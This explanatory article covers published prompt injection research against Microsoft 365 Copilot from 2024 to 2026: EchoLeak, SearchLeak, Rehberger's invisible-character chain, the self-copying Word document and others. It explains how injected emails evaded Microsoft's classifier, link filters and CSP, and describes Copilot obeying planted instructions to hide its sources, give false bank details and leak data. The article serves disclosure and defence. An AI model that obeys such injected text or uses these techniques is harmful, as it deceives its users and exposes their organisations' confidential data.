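# Outside researchers' prompt injection attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 to 2026

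## How an email can steer Copilot, and the attacks shown in 2024

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations and builds into Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. A large language model (LLM) writes its answers using the organisation's emails, files, chats and meetings, along with the public web, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* Copilot Personal, the consumer chatbot, is a different product. Strangers can email employees, so some of the text Copilot reads comes from outside the organisation. Since 2024, researchers outside Microsoft have publicly shown that such text can make Copilot deceive the employee using it, or leak company data to whoever wrote the text.

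### From a question to an answer

When an employee asks Copilot how many days of holiday the company allows, Copilot first searches for documents that may be relevant, because the model has never seen the company's policy. Microsoft calls this step grounding and limits the search to data the employee has permission to see. The general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* uses the same holiday example to explain that Copilot then joins Microsoft's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's question, and the documents into one text. The model receives this text, called its context, and writes an answer, which Copilot shows to the employee.

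An email can steer Copilot because its model has no separate input reserved for instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions in plain language, and a command in an email reaches the model in the same form as a request from the employee. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, got Copilot to print parts of its own context and found that each file arrived as a few lines giving its title, type and date, then a label, then the contents. The labels are ordinary text, so an outsider can type them too.

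Microsoft (2025) defines indirect prompt injection as a technique in which an attacker injects text that the model "misinterprets as legitimate instructions". The user is the victim, rather than the attacker as in a direct injection. Even a plain text file can carry an indirect injection.

An attacker who wants data must also move it out of the organisation, which is called exfiltration. This requires an outgoing channel, meaning any route by which Copilot's output can cause data to reach an outside server. For example, if Copilot writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains the data, the employee's browser sends the data when it fetches the image. A link does the same when somebody clicks it.

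Three defences come up repeatedly below. Microsoft uses its XPIA classifier to catch injected instructions before they reach the model. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect injection. Link removal keeps links to outside addresses out of the answer so that the user can't click them. Willison (2025) noted that by then Copilot was supposed to show links only to approved internal targets. A Content Security Policy (CSP) lists the domains from which a web page may load content, which stops the browser from fetching an image from an attacker's server.

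### Assistants built with Copilot Studio

Much of the early public evidence came from two talks that Michael Bargury gave in August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Bargury had been a senior security architect at Microsoft before he co-founded Zenity, which sells products for securing AI assistants and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

The first talk, on 7 August, covered Copilot Studio, a tool that lets employees build chatbots without writing code. Some 50,000 organisations had used it by then, according to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024). Bargury mainly criticised the settings. Many of the bots were open to the public internet and required no sign-in. Builders could also embed their own credentials in a bot, which let a stranger who chatted with it use the builder's access to company systems.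 Embedded credentials were the default for many months, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*. In another case, a builder meant to connect a bot to a public SharePoint site, but the bot could also reach a private one on the same network.

Bargury's team searched the web for open bots and found tens of thousands. The team released CopilotHunter, a tool that looks for these bots and tests what information each one exposes. Bargury told Dark Reading that Microsoft had fixed the issues he found and had given administrators new controls, including one that stops employees from creating bots they can share publicly.

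These attacks don't require an injected email, because an open bot answers anyone who finds it. The fix is to require a sign-in and not give the bot anyone's credentials. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the subject of the second talk, has no such simple fix, because it is designed to read messages from other people.

### Three attacks that start with an outsider's email

Halfway through his talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot* on 8 August, Bargury (2024) reported that his team had failed to do the two things an outside attacker needs to do, get in and get data out. Copilot could reach the internet only through Bing, and it would not print web addresses or images. In the second half, he showed how the team had got round these limits by finding a way in, a means of controlling Copilot and a way to get data out. He called the combination "remote Copilot execution", after remote code execution, the class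 of flaw that lets an outsider run programs on someone else's machine.

An attacker could reach Copilot by sending an employee an email. If the employee asked for a summary of recent email, Copilot would read the attacker's message along with the rest. According to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), an attacker could also use Teams messages or calendar invitations, and Copilot could read Teams messages from outsiders even when the employee had not accepted them. Copilot also did not distinguish external senders from internal ones, which Bargury illustrated with a real colleague and an impostor of the same name.

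Attackers controlled Copilot through instructions in the message, written to override both the system prompt and the employee's question. Zenity Labs said the wording was nothing special and estimated that if Microsoft blocked it, finding a replacement would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most. The researchers published no measurements to support this estimate. Still, they had found ten separate security mechanisms in Copilot and bypassed them all.

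The team then showed three things an outsider could do.

In the first demonstration, an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gives the attacker's account number while citing a genuine company file as the source. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains that references are meant to show users what data an answer is based on and where it came from. The attack worked because the model itself writes the marker that links a statement to a source, and the injected text could control which marker it wrote. An employee who checked the reference would have seen a real document with a familiar name, and would have had to open it and compare the account numbers to discover the fraud.

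That attack sends no data out of the company, so link removal and CSP don't stop it. The remaining defenses are the classifier and whatever checks the company makes before it pays an invoice.

The second demonstration showed how Copilot could lure an employee to a phishing site. The employee asks how to reach an administration page, and Copilot answers with a link to a page the attacker controls. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) describes a version in which the link led to a fake Microsoft login page that would have collected the victim's password. Copilot refused to print web addresses, but the attack still worked, apparently because Copilot would cite pages that Bing returned, and the injected text made it search for the attacker's page and cite it.

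The third sent company data out through Bing search. Copilot could query Bing but could not open the pages it found, so a search alone sent nothing to the attacker's server. The injected text therefore had Copilot look in company files for the answer to a yes-or-no question about quarterly earnings, then search for one of two web pages depending on the answer. Copilot showed the employee a link to that page and presented it as a link to the email summary. Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, points out that the attack depended on tricking the user into clicking that link. The owner of the two pages could then learn the answer by seeing which one received a visit.

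This channel can leak very little data. A yes or no is one bit, and a later slide gives a figure of 17 bits, seemingly for a refined version. That would be enough to identify one value among about 131,000, but far too little to carry a document. The technique showed that a search function that never opens a page can still help leak information, and researchers returned to Bing as an outgoing channel after 2025.

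### Attacks that start with a hijacked account

The other demonstrations in the talk assumed that the attacker had already taken over an employee's account. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* labels these "post-compromise" and lists them separately from the three above. Press coverage was less careful about this distinction. For example, *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) describes the bank-details injection as a use of LOLCopilot, the tool that Bargury released with the talk, but Zenity's list connects the tool with hijacked accounts.

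LOLCopilot automatically sends questions to Copilot from inside the hijacked account. One module finds the victim's closest collaborators, important documents and password-reset emails. For each collaborator, another module looks up the latest exchange and has Copilot draft a reply in the victim's style that includes the attacker's link. Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues (2024) report in *Living off Microsoft Copilot* that the tool worked with Copilot's default configuration. Bargury told TechTarget that Zenity had deliberately made it very slow to discourage large-scale use.

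Another demonstration used Copilot to retrieve sensitive content without triggering company rules meant to stop it from spreading. Those rules rely partly on sensitivity labels attached to files. Bargury noted in his slides that this leaves gaps, because companies do not label everything and Teams messages never carry labels.

An intruder with a stolen account could do all of this by hand, since Copilot searches only what the account's owner is allowed to see, but Copilot makes it faster. Bargury argued that a convincing personal email that used to take a hacker days would take minutes, and that the intruder could send hundreds.

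### Microsoft's reply

Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, responded that the risks when an intruder who is already inside abuses AI are "similar to other post-compromise techniques" (Thurrott, *Security Researcher Demos Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference*, 2024). He added that monitoring and prevention across a company's systems and identities help limit or stop such behaviour. *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Misner also said Microsoft appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the vulnerabilities.

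This is a fair reply to LOLCopilot, because once somebody has stolen an account, the theft is the main failure and the usual defences against stolen accounts apply. It does not address the three email attacks, in which the attacker has stolen nothing beforehand and identity systems register a legitimate employee asking a legitimate question. Zenity Labs wrote that, as of 11 August 2024, Microsoft's existing security products neither blocked nor detected these email attacks, and that the two companies were still working on mitigations. The post gives no date for a fix. Zenity Labs described Microsoft's security teams as highly engaged and instead criticised how difficult it is to monitor Copilot from outside. Zenity sells such monitoring.

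Lazzaro noted that the demonstrations were proofs of concept and no evidence that criminals were using Copilot widely in these ways.

### Rehberger's invisible characters

The Bing demonstration leaked a few bits, but a second researcher, Johann Rehberger, had already shown Microsoft how to extract the text of whole emails. He presented the attack at the HITCON conference on 24 August 2024 and described it two days later in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

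Rehberger's attack begins like Bargury's, with instructions in an email or a shared document. When the user asks Copilot about that item, the instructions make Copilot search for other emails and documents. Rehberger expected injected text to change what Copilot wrote, since nobody had a fix for that, but he was surprised that it could also make Copilot fetch more of the victim's data without asking the victim. In his demonstrations, Copilot searched for sales figures and for one-time login codes for the messaging service Slack.

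Rehberger then needed a way to send the data out. Images would have been the easiest route, since a browser loads them without a click, but he had reported that flaw in Bing Chat, a predecessor of Copilot, in 2023, and Microsoft had fixed it. He used links instead. A link with somebody's email pasted into the address looks suspicious, so he hid the data with ASCII smuggling. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes a set of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters and digits but do not appear on screen, though a model can still write them. The injected text included a worked example of the encoding, and Copilot then produced a harmless-looking link with the contents of the stolen email hidden in its address. If the user clicked the link, the browser sent the hidden text to the attacker's server, where the attacker could decode it.

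Microsoft took some time to treat this as serious. Rehberger reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles such reports, closed the case the next day as low severity. The characters leak nothing on their own. Rehberger replied that they would matter as part of a chain, got no response, and on 10 February submitted the whole chain, which stole sales data. Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. In April he told Microsoft that he planned to present the attack at a conference, but he held off when Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. In mid-May the team was still working on what MSRC called a comprehensive fix.

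Microsoft fixed the flaw less than five months after Rehberger sent in the full chain, but the exact date is unclear. On 2 July he asked about the status of the case because his demonstration had stopped working, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* says that Microsoft patched the flaw "by July 2024".

How Microsoft fixed it is also unknown. Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying the tag characters, stop calling its search tools automatically, and ideally stop displaying clickable links at all. He could not tell which of these changes Microsoft had made, and MSRC did not answer when he asked it to share the details so that other companies could learn from them. He reported only that his exploits no longer worked and that links seemed to have stopped appearing some months earlier. Bargury's slides from the same month list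 the absence of web addresses and images among Copilot's defences, so link removal is the most likely fix. A year later Microsoft wrote that it had blocked the generation of "certain untrusted links" to prevent exfiltration, but it did not connect this to Rehberger's report.

If that reading is right, Microsoft blocked the channel for sending data out but did not fix the prompt injection itself. Rehberger wrote in the same post that prompt injection was still possible.

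### What the victim still had to do

Nobody had to open the attacker's email, but the victim had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context. The attacker therefore had to guess roughly what the victim would ask. Zenity Labs considered this very easy, because a general idea of the question was enough and Microsoft offered users ready-made prompts, the first of which asked for a summary of their email. A question about a particular supplier's bank account is harder to predict, though someone who knows that the company is about to pay that supplier could make a good guess.

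After that, each of these attacks still needed a person to do something, such as send money to the wrong account or type a password into the wrong page. In both Bargury's Bing demonstration and Rehberger's chain, someone had to click a link before data could leave the company, and a wary employee might have refused. EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* as a "zero-click" attack using a single email, required no click.

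## EchoLeak, reported in January 2025 and disclosed that June

EchoLeak is a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider take data from a company by sending one of its employees an email. Unlike Rehberger's chain of the year before, it didn't need the victim to click a link. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security startup, found it in January 2025 after spending about three months reverse engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft fixed the flaws in May, and the two companies made them public on 11 June. Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

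### An unread email and a question about leave

Suppose an employee has Copilot summarise a confidential contract, then asks it in the same chat how to request a leave of absence. An email from an outsider has been unread in the employee's mailbox since that morning.

The attacker first needs Copilot to retrieve that email. Many retrieval systems use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, or a point in space, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The system then picks the passages closest to the question. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot works this way, since Microsoft has not published the details. An email about one topic occupies one point, and the system retrieves it only for questions near that point. Aim wanted its email to occupy many points, a technique Ravia calls RAG spraying. An attacker can do this with many emails or,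 as Aim did, with one long email that the system splits into pieces.

Aim considered filling the email with slightly garbled copies of the same text, which a language model can still read but an embedding model may place far apart. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, the cosine similarity between a text and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science, scored higher. But Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not tune the copies. Instead, it wrote the email as a series of workplace guides on topics such as onboarding, common HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions under each heading. The employee's question matches the guide about leave, and Copilot adds that guide to the context alongside the company's real leave policy.

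Copilot had no defence against this step, because it is supposed to search the mailbox, which contains mail from strangers. Reddy and Gujral assume that the company's spam filter lets the email through, since it is plain text with no malware attached.

Microsoft's XPIA classifier was supposed to catch the instructions before they reached the model. Aim got past it by addressing them to the employee and never mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI, so the email resembled ordinary office mail that asks its reader to do something. So much legitimate email does this that a classifier strict enough to block it all would make Copilot useless for reading mail. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train these classifiers, and that such collections are scarce. He considers emails like Aim's inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible.

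The model now has the question, the leave policy, the earlier exchange about the contract and the attacker's text in one context. The attacker's instructions are to choose the most sensitive information in that context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's permission limits don't block this, because the employee is allowed to see everything in the context. At this point only the model's training could prevent the leak, and the model follows the instructions.

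According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the context, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. What the attacker received therefore depended on what the employee was doing. In this example, the contract leaks because the employee discussed it in the same chat. If the employee had asked about leave in a fresh chat, the attacker might have received little more than the leave policy. Some accounts describe a broader reach. Goldman, for example, describes Copilot going through internal files on the email's instructions. Rehberger had made Copilot run new searches for the victim's data, but Ravia describes no such step in EchoLeak.

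### Getting the data out

Microsoft's link filter should have deleted the attacker's address from Copilot's answer. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. In a standard Markdown link, the address comes straight after the words that the reader clicks, and the filter removed such links when they pointed outside the company. Markdown also has a reference style, in which the address appears elsewhere in the text and a label connects it to the clickable words. The filter did not recognise this style, which Willison describes as a lesser-known format that Microsoft forgot to cover. This is the most ordinary failure in the chain, an omission that a programmer can fix without solving prompt injection.

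Aim could use that gap alone for an attack that needed one click, much like Rehberger's. To remove the click, the researchers had Copilot write an image instead of a link, since browsers load images automatically. Microsoft's filter covered images too, but had the same gap.

The last defence, the Content Security Policy, stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's own domain. However, Microsoft's list of allowed domains had about 30 entries, many of which covered every address under a Microsoft domain. Aim searched the allowed domains for a service that would forward a request.

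It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's product for internal websites, where an attacker can set up their own site. A SharePoint function for embedding outside content would fetch any address given to it. This variant worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Microsoft had already closed some easier routes through SharePoint, for example by no longer letting developers put code that runs on the server into their pages.

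Aim then found a Teams service that did the same thing without an invitation. In the leave example, the employee's browser requests an image from Teams, which the policy allows. The Teams service then requests the attacker's address, and the contract details arrive in the attacker's server log. The browser applies the policy only to its own requests, so the policy does not cover this second request. Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, but a redirect would have sent the browser itself to the attacker's domain, and the browser would have applied the policy again.

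The employee could still have become suspicious if Copilot had cited a stranger's email as a source for its answer about leave. But the email told Copilot never to refer to it, on the pretext of compliance, and Copilot followed the instruction. The attacker's text controlled the references, as in Bargury's bank-details demonstration. The employee would have seen an answer about leave and perhaps, as Reddy and Gujral suggest, what looked like a broken image.

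### The term "LLM scope violation"

Aim calls the core of the attack an LLM scope violation. By Ravia's definition, this occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In the example, an email from outside the company makes the model use an internal contract.

Ravia compares this to a low-privilege program that borrows the rights of a high-privilege one. On Unix systems, a "setuid" program runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. The standard example is the program for changing passwords, which any user can run and which edits a file that only the administrator may change. If such a program has a flaw, an ordinary user can misuse the administrator's rights. In Ravia's comparison, the email is the low-privilege program and the model is the setuid program. The email had no rights of its own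 but used the employee's, so Copilot's permission checks did not stop it.

The comparison is less helpful for finding a remedy. Unix records which user started a setuid program, and the program can check that record before it acts. Copilot's model had no similar record of who wrote each part of its context.

To support the new term, Ravia cites another precedent, the naming of the stack overflow. This is one kind of buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Having a specific name for it helped engineers develop the stack canary, a known value placed in memory so that the program can detect when something has overwritten it. Ravia hopes that a precise name for this kind of injection will lead to equally precise defences.

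Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, because he thinks all prompt injection comes from the model's inability to take the source of a text into account. Ravia himself says that indirect prompt injection is the best existing classification for EchoLeak.

The term covers a narrower group of attacks than indirect prompt injection. Bargury's phishing demonstration was an indirect prompt injection but not a scope violation, because it only changed which link Copilot showed the employee. His Bing demonstration and Rehberger's chain, both from the year before, fit Aim's definition because they made Copilot use company data on an outsider's instructions. It is therefore hard to accept Ravia's description of scope violation as a new exploitation technique. The term is more useful as a hint that defenders should look for outside text that refers to inside data.

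Even that hint is difficult to turn into a filter. An employee who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the company's contract is asking it to combine outside text with internal data. To distinguish this request from an attack, a filter would need information about where each passage came from and what the employee asked for. Some defences that researchers proposed afterwards are designed to track the sources of text.

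Aim also had a commercial reason to define a new category. Ravia writes that existing public guardrails do not stop scope violations and that Aim has developed guardrails that do, but gives no test results for them.

### How far "zero-click" and "first" hold

EchoLeak was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. But the employee did have to ask Copilot about something the email covered, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that EchoLeak was the equivalent of a zero-click attack on a mobile phone. The strongest attacks of that kind take over a phone when a message arrives, whatever its owner does next. Goldman also writes that Copilot reads the email while scanning the mailbox in the background,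 which would make EchoLeak more like those phone attacks, but in Ravia's account Copilot retrieves the email when the employee asks a question.

This condition would not have protected many people, because employees use Copilot to ask such questions and the email had to match only one of them.

The broadest version of Aim's claim to be first is that EchoLeak is the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opens by calling it "a world first" before attributing the claim to the researchers. Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered prompt injection attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Neither statement fits the earlier record. Rehberger's Copilot chain came earlier, as did the image flaw he reported in Bing Chat, which needed no click. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025),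 which Rehberger co-wrote, describes another of his attacks, on the ChatGPT app for Mac, which he had published in September 2024. Text in a document or on a website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's conversations to an attacker through an invisible image. Willison wrote that he had already seen attacks of this general type in "a dozen different products".

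Ravia's narrower claim is better supported. He says that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or page, or could leak only very restricted data. For example, the Mac attack began when the user brought the malicious text into ChatGPT, and Bargury's Bing channel leaked only a few bits. In EchoLeak, Copilot itself retrieved an email that the employee had never looked at, and the attack could then send out any text in the context without a click. None of the earlier attacks described here did all of this, though it is impossible to know whether someone had done it privately.

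Aim showed that the whole chain worked against the real product. Microsoft's decision to issue an advisory and a fix supports this and is the only outside confirmation. Reddy and Gujral's case study is useful for following the steps and dates, but they worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

Aim did not publish how often the attack worked. Ravia writes that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about "various topics", but he does not say how many topics or attempts there were. He also does not say how often the classifier let the email through or how often the model obeyed it. These rates matter because a language model can respond differently to the same input, and an attack that rarely works is less of a threat than one that always does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a reported 100% success rate in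 repeated tests of ShadowLeak, a similar attack in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. For EchoLeak, the evidence supports at most that the attack was possible and that Aim could make it work on several topics.

### Microsoft's fix and the two severity scores

Aim reported the flaw to MSRC in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 for it on 9 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further issues around the flaw in May. Microsoft completed a server-side fix in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete and published its findings on 11 June, the same day Microsoft issued its advisory.

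Gruss called the five months "on the (very) high side" and said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve and educate the right teams at Microsoft. Novelty can only be part of the reason, because MSRC had already dealt with Rehberger's similar chain the year before, and that fix also took nearly five months. EchoLeak did involve more products, since the leak ran through Teams.

Microsoft gave the vulnerability a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could strike over the network without an account, that the attack was not complex, and that the damage to confidentiality was high. Unlike NVD, Microsoft also judged that the attacker could alter some data and affect systems beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope (a separate idea from Aim's "scope violation").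 Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the limited ability to alter data raises it to 9.3.

Both also recorded that the attack needed no user interaction. The version of CVSS they used offers only "none" or "required", and the employee's question to Copilot falls between the two. If they had chosen "required", the scores would have been 8.2 and 6.5. Neither score measures how likely the attack was to succeed.

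A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had let the company address the issue "before our customers were impacted". Aim said it knew of no affected customers, and three days after the disclosure the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Microsoft was best placed to look for suspicious requests because it runs the servers involved, including the Teams service, but it did not say how it had checked or how far back its records went. Even if nobody attacked them, customers were vulnerable until Microsoft fixed the flaw.

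Aim's statements conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But on its EchoLeak web page, Aim blames Copilot's default configuration and notes that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails, which would have kept the attacker's text out of the context. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options. If so, the setting may not have existed while the flaw was open, but none of these sources gives a date for it.

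Microsoft has said little about what it changed. The spokesperson mentioned updated products and additional layers of defence, and the CVE record describes the flaw in one sentence. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. That would close the gap in link removal, but it would not help the model distinguish an outsider's instructions from an employee's. Aim's research team, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, later found three more zero-click chains in Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) published in *ReLeak*.

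## Attacks found after the EchoLeak fix, up to December 2026

In the eighteen months between the EchoLeak disclosure and ReLeak, other researchers kept finding ways to get data out of Copilot. In October 2025 the security researcher Adam Logue described an attack that used Copilot's diagrams. When an employee asked Copilot to summarise an Office document, hidden instructions in the document made Copilot fetch the employee's recent emails. Copilot then drew a diagram with what looked like a login button, whose link contained the emails in encoded form. If the employee clicked the button, the browser sent the emails to the attacker's server. Microsoft's link removal evidently did not cover links inside diagrams, and Microsoft fixed the flaw by making those links unclickable.

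Rehberger, who had hidden stolen emails in invisible characters in 2024, reported more Copilot attacks to Microsoft in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes these attacks, which affected both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer product. One way to send stolen data out was through Copilot's preview of HTML, the language of web pages. Microsoft 365 Copilot had also gained a memory that lasts from one chat to the next, which Rehberger used to make the data theft persist. Microsoft has since patched these flaws (CVE-2026-24299).

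### SearchLeak

In the SearchLeak attack, an employee who has just received an email with a login code in its title might click a link that a stranger sent in a chat. The link leads to the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious domains let it through. As on many search engines, the address can include a search query. But Copilot treated the query as a request to carry out and started on it as soon as the page opened, according to *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the research team at the data security company Varonis.

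In Varonis's demonstration, the query told Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. Microsoft built the search page to find company emails, meetings and files, so it does less than the ordinary Copilot chat, but the attack needed only a search. Varonis calls this entry point parameter-to-prompt injection because the part of a web address that holds a query is called a parameter.

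In this attack, the instructions arrived where the employee's own question normally goes, rather than in something Copilot was reading, as in the email attacks. A defence that separates the employee's question from retrieved documents would therefore have treated the attacker's text as trusted. A simpler defence, such as showing the employee the query and waiting for them to confirm it, might have worked better.

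To block images in the answer, Microsoft wrapped it in a code block, which makes the browser display formatting commands as plain text instead of acting on them. However, Copilot added the wrapper only after it had finished writing, while the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived. The browser therefore requested the image before the wrapper could make the image command harmless. This is a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

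The Content Security Policy still stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed every address under Bing's domain. When someone gives Bing's image search the address of an image, Bing's servers fetch the image to analyse it. So the employee's browser sent a request to Bing, Bing fetched the attacker's address, which contained the login code, and the attacker could read the code in their server's log. This is called server-side request forgery. As with the Teams service in EchoLeak, the policy did not cover Bing's request.

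The employee only had to click the link. They might have seen Copilot work for a moment and then give an odd answer, but by then closing the page would not have stopped the attack.

Varonis writes that the attack could reach anything the employee could, including calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. In its example, the attack takes the title of a single email, which can be enough to break into an account. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that login codes and password-reset links in an inbox often remain valid for several minutes.

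Varonis also argues that each of the three weaknesses was necessary and that the AI weakness connected the other two, which were old and well-known kinds of web flaw. This is true of the chain Varonis built, but an attacker could replace the link with another entry point, and ReLeak later reached a Bing relay from an email.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (CVE-2026-42824, 4 June 2026) describes the flaw in one sentence as a command injection. Varonis published its report eleven days later without explaining which of the three weaknesses Microsoft had fixed. Varonis advises developers to clean an AI system's output when the browser displays it, rather than afterwards. According to The Next Web, Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use.

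Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, but its CVSS score was 6.5, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, whereas The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the database's. Under the CVSS formula, the same attack would score 7.5 if the victim did not have to click.

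### Reprompt and CoSnitch, two attacks on the consumer product

Varonis had already used this kind of link in an attack called Reprompt, which some summaries merge with SearchLeak. Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the instructions in it, and the attacker's server then sent more. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* points out that nobody could tell from the first instructions alone what the attacker was stealing.

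Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft therefore knew about this entry point in one product for about ten months before Varonis published an attack that used it in the enterprise product. Varonis's researchers were surprised that it worked there, since the enterprise product is supposed to have additional safeguards.

EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were disclosed over the course of a year, not the six months reported by The Next Web, which also says that each got past protections the previous fix was supposed to establish. Reprompt was a flaw in a different product, so SearchLeak is weak evidence that a fix to Microsoft 365 Copilot failed. It is better evidence that Microsoft did not apply what it learned from Reprompt to Microsoft 365 Copilot in time.

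Varonis also reported CoSnitch, another attack on consumer Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes an attack that combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's memory. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could write the attacker's instructions into that memory. The instructions remained after a change of password or device, and the victim had to find and clear them by hand. According to the United Nations University, the flaw affected only Copilot Personal, and Varonis reported it in December 2025.

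Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), published on 18 August 2026, lists the affected product as "Copilot Web". It gives a CVSS score of 8.8, records no exploitation and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw. It credits a Microsoft employee, a Varonis researcher and a third person, which suggests that people inside Microsoft had also found the flaw.

### A Word document that copies its own instructions

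On 28 July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that corrupts documents rather than stealing them. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) explains how it spreads. An employee uses Copilot in Word to write a report based on a document that contains hidden instructions. The instructions make Copilot alter the figures, for example by halving them, and hide a copy of the instructions in the new report. If a colleague later uses that report as a source, the same thing can happen again.

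The instructions are in small white type, so a reader does not see them. Word removes colour and font size before it passes the text to the model, so the model receives the instructions in the same form as the rest of the document. Microsoft could make Word leave out text that a reader cannot see, but an attacker could still put instructions in a footnote of a long document and hope that nobody reads it.

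Måløy calls this one of the first public demonstrations of an "AI worm" that spreads through normal work in a mainstream office suite. The attack copies itself like a worm, but the best-known computer worms spread across networks without anyone's help. Here, somebody has to give each infected file to Copilot and pass the result on. Both are ordinary office tasks, so this requirement slows the attack more than it prevents it.

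The attack does not send data out, so link removal and the Content Security Policy do not stop it, and they would not have stopped Bargury's bank-details demonstration in 2024. The damage can spread further than in that demonstration, where the victim received one false answer, because other people can base their work on an altered report. After the first copy, the attacker's text is also in a document that a colleague wrote, so telling Copilot to ignore email from outsiders would no longer protect the company.

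Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft in March. Microsoft made two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw, and the attack still worked 144 days after his report. (The "disclosure" in Constantin's headline is this private report, not the July publication.) Måløy withheld the exact text he had used. By then, Microsoft had sold 30 million paid Copilot seats.

### ReLeak

Simonovich published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that found EchoLeak now works as Cato AI Labs.

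Like EchoLeak, all three ReLeak chains start when Copilot retrieves an unread email while answering an employee's ordinary question, and they are "zero-click" in that sense. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's defences against cross-prompt injection blocked none of them.

The attack chains send data out through different channels. Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and closed the three channels on separate dates.

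| Outgoing channel | Identifier | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image that Bing relays | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| A link in a file that Copilot creates | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Code that Copilot runs | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

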